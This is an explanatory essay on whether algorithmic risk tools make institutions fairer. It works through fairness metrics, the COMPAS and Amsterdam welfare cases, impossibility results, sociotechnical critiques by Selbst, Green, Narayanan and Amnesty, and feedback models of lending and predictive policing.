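# Does an AI system make an institution fairer? How the answer depends on the social system it enters

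## What a fairness metric measures and what it leaves out

Courts, welfare offices, banks and employers use software to predict how people will behave, and then act on the predictions. Prediction of reoffending goes back to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the twentieth century, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body of computing researchers. Concern that such tools treat some groups worse than others has since produced a research field, algorithmic fairness, and many *fairness metrics*. These are statistics that compare how a tool treats different groups, such as men and women, or citizens and foreigners.

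Most of these metrics are *local*, meaning that an analyst can compute them from the tool's inputs, its outputs and the recorded labels (the outcomes on file for past cases) without visiting the office that uses the tool. But what happens to a person depends on the whole *sociotechnical system*, which is the tool together with the people, rules, incentives and organisations that determine what it does in practice. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that fairness is a property of this wider system. If so, a court could become less fair by adopting a tool that passes every local test, or fairer by adopting one that fails a test. Once the metrics are defined, simple arithmetic can show how.

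### From risk score to error rate

Tools of this kind usually produce a *risk score*, a number that predicts how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal justice, rates a defendant's likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10. The city of Amsterdam built a model that scored welfare applications by how much they warranted investigation. Someone then has to choose a threshold. In Amsterdam, applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a journalistic account based on the city's documents and test results.

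The threshold turns a score into a flag, and each flag is right or wrong. Setting the flags against the recorded labels sorts everyone into the four cells of a *confusion matrix*:

| | Tool flags the person | Tool leaves the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is warranted | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Flag is not warranted | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The common metrics are all ratios of these four counts and differ only in which counts go in the numerator and denominator. The figures below are for the first version of Amsterdam's model.

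| Metric | Formula | Meaning | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | Share of the group that the tool flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Among people the tool should leave alone, the share it flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
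| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | Among people the tool flags, the share it flags wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the selection rate, the false positive rate and the false positive share, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a groundless investigation does harm, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so the groups should bear that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this metric measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

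Even when the same share of each group is wrongly flagged, innocent people in one group can face a higher risk of being flagged than innocent people in the other. The figures from Lighthouse Reports imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data, but only 40% of the non-Dutch, had files that did not warrant investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant with a clean file would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch applicant with a clean file a 37% chance.

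American employment law uses a cruder measure, the *disparate impact ratio*, which divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group, normally the group with the highest rate. In guidelines that date from 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on very small numbers. The ratio comes from hiring, where being selected is the good outcome. In Amsterdam the good outcome was to avoid a flag, which 65.42% of Dutch and 46.96% of non-Dutch applicants did, giving a ratio of 0.72. The ratio is simple to compute because it takes no account of who deserved a flag, but this also limits what anyone can conclude from it.

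The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines that contain it are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions, and the federal personnel office (OPM) has removed them from its own regulations. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding parts of the guidelines, but had not done so when National Law Review described the plan. The 0.80 threshold is still widely used as a statistical warning sign.

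### Why the metrics cannot all be equal

When groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of people who truly have the outcome, it is normally impossible to build a tool that comes out equal on every fairness measure.

Suppose police will rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in a high-rate group and 200 of 1,000 in a low-rate group. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people whom police will rearrest, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the high-rate group, it flags 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. Since 500 people in that group will not be rearrested, the false positive rate is 40%. In the low-rate group, it flags 200 people, 120 correctly and 80 wrongly. Since 800 people in that group will not be rearrested, the false positive rate is 10%. The rates differ even though nobody has biased the tool against either group. A group with more rearrests receives more flags, and therefore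 more wrong ones, and has fewer people who will not be rearrested, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

This was the arithmetic behind a famous quarrel. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements were true and that, given the data, the second made an imbalance in error rates unavoidable. With p for the base rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and FNR for the false negative rate (the share of true cases that the tool misses), the false positive rate must satisfy

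FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With an FDR and FNR of 40% for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

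A designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. Chouldechova estimated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, would make the tool miss about 70% of the black defendants who go on to reoffend. The designer could instead let flags be somewhat less reliable for one group, for example by setting a separate threshold for each, which Chouldechova thought might be preferable in some cases.

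*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result that applies to the scores themselves, without a threshold. It considers three conditions. First, a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in each group. Second, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in each group. Third, people who do not have the outcome should also get the same average score in each group. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can come close to holding only if one of those exceptions is close to true. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's.

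Where base rates differ between groups, every imperfect tool will fail some reasonable fairness metric, and so will every judge and caseworker. A tool's failure on one metric is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it has made things worse than they were under the system it replaced.

The base rates may also be wrong, because they are rates of *recorded* outcomes. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data contain only the offences that came to official notice. Chouldechova cited FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, some people counted as non-reoffenders did reoffend but were never caught, and the error rates are off by an unknown amount. In Amsterdam the labels came from past investigations, and the city conceded that they involved subjective judgement.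 More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although the caseworkers' screening flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

### Four places to measure

Researchers can look for a disparity in the tool's output, in the human decision that follows, in what later happens to the person, and in the institution over time. A disparity at one of these stages may not reappear at the next.

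*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which the racial gap in an algorithm's error rates differed from the gap in the decisions of the people it advised. Participants judged defendants' risk, some alone and some with the algorithm's advice. The algorithm's own classifications had the widest gap, even though it never saw a defendant's race and the participants did. People who decided alone were among the groups with the narrowest gap, and most of the advised groups fell in between. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would have overestimated the gap in people's decisions. Comparing people with and without advice would have led the auditor to conclude that most forms of the advice widened the gap.

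When a biased human makes the final decision, an algorithm that ignores gender can lead to a larger disparity than one that includes it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a decision-maker who starts with exaggerated beliefs about the difference between two groups. Suppose an evaluator thinks that women score 10 points below men on a mathematics test, when in fact the two do equally well. An algorithm that ignores gender gives one average for everybody, so the evaluator moves both estimates by the same amount and the 10-point gap remains. Separate averages for women and men would be about equal and would pull the two estimates together. In a laboratory test, participants who saw pooled averages rated women below men overall, while with separate averages the difference was too small to detect. If the algorithm decided alone, leaving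 gender out would reduce the disparity.

The harm caused by unequal error rates depends on what an institution does with the ratings. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher in one group. Among people who would not have reoffended, that group then serves 2.4 months more on average (20% of 12 months). Halving the penalty would halve this harm without any change to the tool. Some risk tools are used to steer people towards support, so a high-risk rating may be a benefit. The same 20-point gap would then give more help to the group with more false positives. Chouldechova made the general point that an instrument can satisfy a fairness criterion and still have a disparate impact "depending on how and where it is used".

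The institution itself changes over months and years. A tool may learn from records that its own earlier outputs shaped, which is a *feedback loop*. Applicants also adapt. CCC pointed to websites that tell job seekers which keywords will get a résumé past the software. People who never apply don't appear in a confusion matrix, however good the data. Under the EEOC guidelines, however, a modest difference in selection rates can amount to adverse impact if the employer's conduct has discouraged applicants from one group in particular.

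Laws differ in how much of the selection process they measure. Under the "bottom line" test in the same guidelines, enforcement agencies look at the whole process and, if it has no adverse impact, usually leave its separate parts alone. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* requires an annual audit that calculates selection rates and impact ratios for the hiring software. An employer could do well on one test and badly on the other.

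### The change in disparity

Neither test compares the result with what would have happened without the tool. That is the *baseline*, and the quantity that bears on whether a tool improved fairness is

change in disparity = (gap with the tool) − (gap without the tool).

"Gap" here means the size of the difference between the groups, regardless of which group is worse off. A negative result means the groups are treated more similarly than before.

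In a hypothetical court, officials use a tool to decide whom to hold before trial. Groups A and B each contain 700 people who should be released. The tool wrongly flags 140 people in each group, or 20%, so its false positive rates are equal and it passes the test. Officials can override the tool's recommendations, and they do so for 40% of the wrong flags in group A and 20% in group B. For simplicity, the example assumes that they detain nobody the tool did not flag.

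| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrongly flags | 140 (20%) | 140 (20%) | 0 points |
| Officials override | 56 | 28 | |
| Court wrongly detains | 84 (12%) | 112 (16%) | 4 points |

Decisions made with the tool have a gap of 4 points, although the tool itself has none. Selbst and colleagues warned that a tool's fairness guarantee may be worthless if judges depart from its advice more readily in some kinds of case than in others. Whether the tool made the court less fair still depends on how the court behaved before adopting it.

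Suppose the old process wrongly detained 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 4, so the court is fairer by this measure. Now suppose instead that the old process wrongly detained 11% and 13%. The gap has risen from 2 points to 4, so the court is less fair by the same measure. The tool, its metric and the officials' overrides are the same in both cases, so the opposite conclusions are due entirely to the difference in the old process.

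The change in disparity also leaves out whether each group is better or worse off. In the favourable case, wrongful detentions fell from 140 to 112 in group B but rose from 70 to 84 in group A, so the gap narrowed partly because group A was treated worse. In the unfavourable case, they rose in both groups, from 77 to 84 in group A and from 91 to 112 in group B. A court could also close a gap by treating everybody badly, so anyone who reports the change in the gap should also report the level for each group.

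Real baselines are harder to get than invented ones. Amsterdam compared its model with the caseworkers' earlier screening and found that the caseworkers were biased in a different way. They wrongly investigated women more often than men and, it appeared, non-Dutch applicants somewhat less often than Dutch ones. But when the city later ran a live pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city had nothing left to compare it with.

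### What each kind of evidence can show

In 2019, CCC noted that little work had tried to quantify a tool's effects on outcomes. These effects are hard to measure partly because many decisions would have been the same without the tool. Each method recovers some of the numbers in the court example but not others.

An audit of a live system can establish the two 20% figures and, with access to the decision records, the 12% and 16% figures. But it rarely has results from the old process to compare them with. A randomised experiment solves this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without the tool, so that the unaided group provides the baseline. This is the cleanest way to attribute a change to the tool. However, many such experiments use paid volunteers instead of judges, and in a real court people may find it repugnant to decide a defendant's treatment at random.

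Before-and-after studies observe real officials making decisions with real consequences. They can record detention rates of 10% and 20% one year and 12% and 16% the next. But it is hard to rule out the effects of other changes in between, such as a new statute or a change of judges, so these studies are more convincing when they include a similar place that did not adopt the tool. A related method, *regression discontinuity*, compares people who scored just above the threshold with people who scored just below it. Since these people are otherwise nearly alike, any difference in what happens to them is probably due to the flag. This isolates the effect of a flag on borderline cases, but it doesn't show how the institution would have treated the same people without the tool.

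Researchers can use mathematical models to work out the conditions under which a gap would grow or shrink, including over years of retraining that nobody has yet observed. The conclusions are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about how people respond, and the models supply no facts about any particular court. To learn why officials override 40% of wrong flags in one group and 20% in the other, researchers have to watch the officials work or interview them. Interviews and observation can also identify people who gave up before they applied, though a study of two or three offices cannot establish how large the gap is anywhere else.

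## The argument that fairness belongs to institutions, and its critics

Students of computer science learn early to treat a system as a black box, described only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between the two. This habit, called *abstraction*, lets programmers reuse one piece of software in many places. Selbst and colleagues argued that it misleads researchers on algorithmic fairness. These researchers drew the box around a model and its data, and then tried to make its contents fair.

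Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of criminal justice as a whole, because people judge a court by its outcomes. A pretrial risk tool is one part of that system. It predicts, for example, the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing, and the court then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention. A guarantee about the tool does not carry over to the whole system. A developer may promise that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But a judge who follows the scores only some of the time is in effect using different thresholds, which the promise does not cover.

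They concluded that calling a tool fair apart from its setting is a *category error*, which means giving a thing a property that only another kind of thing can have. They compared the tool to a mobile phone, which cannot make a call without a network and a phone company, however well designed it is.

### The five traps

Selbst and colleagues named five traps that come from defining the system being studied too narrowly. Leaving the judge out of the analysis is an example of the *framing trap*. The *portability trap* is moving a tool, or a definition of fairness, into a setting it was not made for. Even two courts in different jurisdictions may have different fairness problems.

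The *formalism trap* is the assumption that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. Similarly, a low ratio under the four-fifths rule is only the first step in a discrimination case. The employer can then try to show that the test is job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can respond that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

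The *solutionism trap* is starting from the technology without asking whether the institution needs it. A court that released people charged with non-violent crimes by default would have much less use for a risk score.

The *ripple effect trap* is to assume that introducing the tool will leave the institution unchanged. This trap matters most for the change in disparity, because it concerns how the tool affects everything around it.

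### How a tool changes the institution around it

People change their behavior when they know they are being measured, which sociologists call *reactivity*. Borrowers learn to game their credit scores, and academics their publication counts. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants, among other things, how many of their friends had been arrested, and it is easy to guess which answer looks bad. If the developers built the tool on honest answers, it will misjudge people who stop giving them. If defendants with good lawyers learn the safe answers and the rest do not, error rates for richer and poorer defendants will diverge even if the software stays the same. Judges also react, and may defer to a score because it looks rigorous or resent it as a private company's intrusion into their work. Their response may change once the score becomes routine.

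Groups inside an institution may also use a new tool to gain power. The computer scientist Rob Kling called this *reinforcement politics*, and a typical case is a manager who buys software to monitor subordinates. Selbst and colleagues also cited Stephen Barley's study of two hospitals, where CT scanners became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians. In a court, probation officers traditionally recommend release or detention based on their own observations, and using a score may shift some of that authority away from them. Whoever ends up with the authority decides which of the tool's mistakes to correct, and metrics computed from the tool's outputs won't show that the authority has shifted.

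In the third route, a goal with a number attached can displace goals without one. Selbst and colleagues give the example of sentencing. Criminal law recognises at least seven reasons to punish, which can conflict and which judges have to weigh: prevention, incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence, education, retribution and restoration. A risk score measures dangerousness, which bears mainly on incapacitation, the aim of keeping a dangerous person away from potential victims. A judge who sees a figure for dangerousness and none for the prospect of reform may start to give dangerousness more weight. Sentences would then lengthen for any group with higher scores, without any change in the tool's error rates.

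People with different aims can also take over a tool. A county might adopt risk scores to reduce its jail population, and after an election a new government might use the same scores to keep people in jail.

In 2019, much of the support for these ideas consisted of analogies to hospitals, credit scoring and office software. Selbst and colleagues described the shift in sentencing as a possible consequence and called for more work on when such shifts happen. They also recommended pilot studies, so a court could learn before full deployment whether its judges follow the scores.

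Institutions also influence tools. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and concluded that outcomes depend on the interaction between technical and social structures. They therefore warned against purely social remedies as well as purely technical ones. A legislature that tries to prevent discrimination by forbidding organisations to collect data on ethnicity or gender may deprive engineers of the data they need to correct it.

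### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument of Selbst and colleagues contains a weak claim and a strong one, and many people accept only the weak one.

The weak claim, that a tool's effect on fairness depends on the institution that uses it, is empirical. It would be doubtful if the same tool changed disparity by about the same amount in one court after another, or if tests on the software alone reliably predicted that change. Some evidence supports the claim. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research from Kentucky in which risk assessment benefited white defendants more than black ones because judges in different regions responded to it differently.

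The strong claim is that fairness has no meaning for a tool considered alone. This is a claim about what the word can apply to, so no measurement can refute it directly. A clear case of a tool that is unfair whatever people do with its output would count against the claim.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, think a predictive model can be unjust apart from the decisions it leads to. For example, exam-monitoring software works worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras treat lighter skin as normal. They propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. They also want to judge predictions separately because officials often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, which is circular if we can evaluate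 the prediction only by the decisions it leads to.

This is a good argument against part of the strong claim, because it gives a sense in which a model can be unjust before anyone acts on it. But the principle covers only groups that a society systematically disadvantages, and a confusion matrix doesn't show which groups those are. Lazar and Stone accept that a gap in performance is less objectionable, and may not be unjust at all, when it comes from an innocent statistical artefact. So even before anyone acts on a model, whether it is unjust depends on the society in which people use it.

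*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by comparing two policing tools, one that predicts crime and one that relies on cameras. It proposes asking whether each tool's evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustices. The camera's evidence would still be informative but the predictive tool's would not, which makes it more troubling to punish people based on the prediction. Two tools with the same error rates could still differ in this way, because the difference lies in how the evidence came about.

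Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, defends the strong claim. Narayanan argues that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics that may signal a problem in the wider system, and that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. For example, employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build such products. Lower-income applicants therefore bear most of the indignity of performing for a machine. A bias audit cannot detect this because it compares groups within one tool's pool of applicants. Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies" instead, meaning the whole organisation, including how it sets its goals, turns them into policy and decides individual cases.

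### Where to draw the boundary

One reply is that every evaluation has to set a boundary on what it considers. A court is part of a criminal justice system, which is part of a society that also includes schools, housing and a labour market. If being part of something larger prevents a thing from being fair, then courts cannot be fair either. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) lists the boundary of the system as one dimension on which conceptions of fairness differ; another is who owes fairness to whom.

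Selbst and colleagues conceded that including every relevant person and thing would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They asked researchers to include at least one technical element and one social element, and to say which parts they had examined. They also encouraged researchers who cannot study the setting to state that limit plainly. On these terms, the dispute is about where to draw the boundary around the system being studied, and the serious mistake is to present a result about software as a guarantee about a court.

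*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that fairness concerns what decisions do to people's lives, so it is a property of the prediction and the decision rule together. A court could use the same predictions to detain everyone who scores above 7 or to send them a reminder of their hearing date, and the defendants would be treated very differently. Considering only these two elements suits a fully automated decision, but it is too narrow for a court in which the judge may ignore the rule or defendants change their answers.

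### Software as a remedy for human bias

Some economists and lawyers have argued that discrimination is easier to find and remove in software than in the human mind. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein made this case in 2018, provided that governments regulate the software properly. They wrote that algorithms "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals", a passage Green later criticised in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021). A designer has to decide how much weight to give each goal, which a judge may never have to do explicitly.

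In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) illustrated the argument with two studies of discrimination that he had co-authored. In the earlier one, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of which had distinctively black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The study took months of faxing résumés and setting up voicemail, and it revealed bias on average without identifying any particular firm as biased.

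The later study concerned an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, and that has affected roughly 100 million people. The researchers could examine what the algorithm would do with each of hundreds of thousands of patients. At similar levels of sickness, it rated black patients as lower risk than white ones, because its designers had used health spending as a measure of sickness, and American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who receive extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a corrected prototype, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free assistance. Training people out of implicit bias, by contrast, has had a modest effect at best.

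The health study supports both sides. Nobody could have corrected thousands of doctors as quickly as one algorithm. But to find the fault, the researchers needed to know that spending is a poor guide to need in an unequal health system. An auditor who checked the scores only against recorded spending might have passed the tool. The projected doubling also depends on clinics helping the patients the algorithm selects.

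Similar caution applies to the most striking estimates in favour of prediction. In a simulation that Narayanan discusses, Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors estimated that algorithmic predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while narrowing racial disparities. Those gains require courts to act on the predictions, and Selbst and colleagues warned against assuming that they would.

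Companies and police forces have repaired or withdrawn biased tools. Narayanan's examples include Facebook, which changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon, which scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, and a British police force that altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks such cases are few, and credits them to public scrutiny and legal pressure. Mullainathan would probably not object, since he conceded that the "proper regulation" on which his argument depends did not exist, and that better algorithms would not remove deep structural bias. He argues in his column that biased software is easier to fix than biased people, which is compatible with the view that the effects of a fix depend on the institution.

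Human decisions may also be less opaque than Mullainathan suggested. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a single approach to finding decisions of either kind that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended. An institution that kept good records could apply this approach to its decisions before and after adopting an AI tool.

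### Green's case for substantive fairness

Green objects that even a perfect tool could perpetuate injustice. Take the two groups of 1,000 defendants from the earlier example, in which police will rearrest 500 people from one group and 200 from the other. A perfect tool would flag exactly those people. Because it made no errors, it would satisfy all three conditions that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved incompatible for imperfect tools. If the court detained everyone the tool flagged, it would jail 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Green holds that past and present discrimination puts black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, over and above any bias in arrests. A court that jailed people this way would look fair while punishing black communities for conditions that others had imposed on them.

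Green calls the usual approach *formal* fairness, which means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. The alternative is *substantive* fairness, which considers the social hierarchy that produced the cases and the harm that follows from the decision. Under Green's method, an agency first asks whether a disparity in its data reflects such a hierarchy, and whether its own decisions make the hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary metrics are good enough. Otherwise the agency looks for reforms that would reduce the disparity at its source, such as better access to education or housing, or that would make an adverse decision less harmful. It considers whether software could help only after it has looked for these reforms. Algorithms that clear old criminal records or direct support to high-risk defendants might help.

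Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of satisfying every metric. Reform can change how far the base rates differ and how much an adverse decision harms people, but the mathematical result still holds. A judge who must rule today also cannot wait for a new housing policy, though changes to detention itself can come sooner. Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and observed no increase in reoffending.

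### The case for refusal

When Mullainathan's column appeared, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a split between "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers", who think that AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. The bias-fixers held the prevailing view at the time. The bias-blockers' case has since become more detailed. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, even where a human makes the final decision. Amnesty uses "risk profiling" to mean any assessment of how likely people are to break a law or rule.

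Amnesty bases its argument on human rights law, under which a state needs a reasonable and objective justification for treating people differently on grounds such as race. Past discrimination has shaped the records of crime and fraud, so profiles built from those records will single out groups that are already marginalised. Deleting race from the data does not solve this, because spending patterns, living arrangements and many other variables carry the same information. Amnesty also challenges any justification based on results, saying there is remarkably little published evidence that profiling works in practice and a good deal that it produces false positives. It does not accept human review as a sufficient safeguard, partly because the state has already picked the person out before a reviewer sees the file.

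To support the scientific part of its argument, Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications and consulted nine academic experts. It says it also looked for favourable findings. But it made no new measurements and investigated no new individual cases, and a literature survey cannot show how a particular office would behave without its tool. This matters because an office that gives up a model must still choose whom to investigate. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers' own screening wrongly selected women more often than men. Amnesty's ban would also cover rule-based profiles, so officials could not replace the model with a checklist of risk factors. They could still act on concrete signs that a particular person had committed fraud, which Amnesty distinguishes from profiling.

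Selbst and colleagues took a more conditional position. They favored strongly resisting new technology where a social system is too complex to model, but they would let designers proceed after comparing a tool with existing human practice and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

A welfare office might replace its caseworkers' screening with a model, and a careful study might find fewer wrongful investigations in every group and a smaller gap between groups. Mullainathan could reasonably call this progress. Selbst and colleagues would ask whether it would last as staff and claimants adapted, which further study could settle. Amnesty would have to give up its claim that profiling is inaccurate, at least for this office, but would still object that the state was treating people as suspects because they resembled past offenders. Green would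 still ask what investigation does to poor people and whether the office should investigate so much. Better data would not remove these last two objections, because they rest on values.

Other disputes are factual but hard to resolve. Many critics believe that repairing a tool delays deeper reform of the institution. Narayanan, who shares much of their outlook, says that this is hard to test. Researchers can at least study whether pretrial detention prevents crime. Green cites work that found detention reduces a defendant's offending in the short term but increases it later, with no net effect.

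Deciding how much risk justifies detention involves both facts and values. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people. If they are right, courts have a reason to refuse these tools for detention decisions that is unrelated to disparities between groups. But a reader who valued liberty less than the respondents did could accept Stevenson and Mayson's claims about the tools' accuracy and still favour using them.

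How far an organisation must make up for injustices it did not cause is also a question of values. In 2016 an investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that the service reached less than half as large a share of black residents as of white ones. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks the policy was unjust because it perpetuated the effects of segregation, but doubts that scholars can determine how much of the gap Amazon should have closed. Some definition of fairness fits almost any answer, so Narayanan would leave the decision to democratic politics.

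## Mathematical models of feedback, response and partial adoption

Researchers can use mathematical models to study the ripple effects that Selbst and colleagues described more precisely. They specify how a bank, a police department or a job applicant responds to a tool or a rule, then work out how that response affects the gap between two groups.

### Loans that lower credit scores

A bank that approves the same share of applicants from two groups satisfies a common fairness metric, equal selection rates. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what such a rule does to the borrowers afterwards. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and a borrower who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change from a loan is

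75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds.

If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank makes money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse everyone whose chance is between 67% and 80%, although loans would raise those people's scores on average. If a rule forces the bank to approve more people from a disadvantaged group, it will first approve applicants from that group who are in this range. If the rule requires still more approvals, the bank will have to lend to people whom a loan is likely to hurt.

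Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. A bank lends first to the members most likely to repay.

| Share of the group approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −3.0 |

At 40% the rule helps. At 60% scores still rise, but by less than they would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. At 80% scores fall, which they call *active harm*. The sizes of the groups partly determine how far down the table the bank goes. It can equalise approval rates by lending more to one group or less to the other, and lending more to the disadvantaged group is usually cheaper if that group is small.

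Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the black group's average score. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was more cautious with everybody, and equal approval rates did not lower it. A rule that equalises approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the group's average in either case, though the theory shows that it could in others.

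The scores and repayment rates in this simulation are real, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and no approval rate in the table would lower the group's average. The model also assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same, and it follows people through only one round of lending. Finally, it assumes that the bank knows how likely people are to repay. If the bank underestimates this for the disadvantaged group, it starts out making them too few loans, and a fairness rule then helps in a wider range of cases.

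Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could choose the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most for a limited loss of profit. In the example, that rate is 40% if the lender can afford it. To find it, the lender needs a good forecast of how a loan will affect the borrower, which a confusion matrix does not provide.

### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. The crimes those officers discover are then added to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows whether the incident was in area A or area B. Every day the software draws a ball at random, sends the city's one officer to the matching area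 and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but the record contains 60 incidents from A and 40 from B. The officer goes to A with a probability of 60% and is equally likely to find a crime in either area, so on average 60% of new incidents also come from A. A's expected share of the record therefore stays at 60%. The software doesn't correct this error because it has no record of what the officer would have found in the other area.

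Sixty percent is the average over many hypothetical cities. In any single city, the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If those counts are 60 and 40 incidents, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. If they are 6 and 4, it is about 15 points, so a few chance discoveries in the first weeks could leave B with most of the patrols.

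Whether the software has made policing less fair depends on the baseline. If officers already spent 60% of their time in A, the software has on average left the disparity unchanged, though the department can now say that the data support it. If the department previously divided its patrols equally and the 60/40 record was an accident, the software has created a disparity of 20 percentage points.

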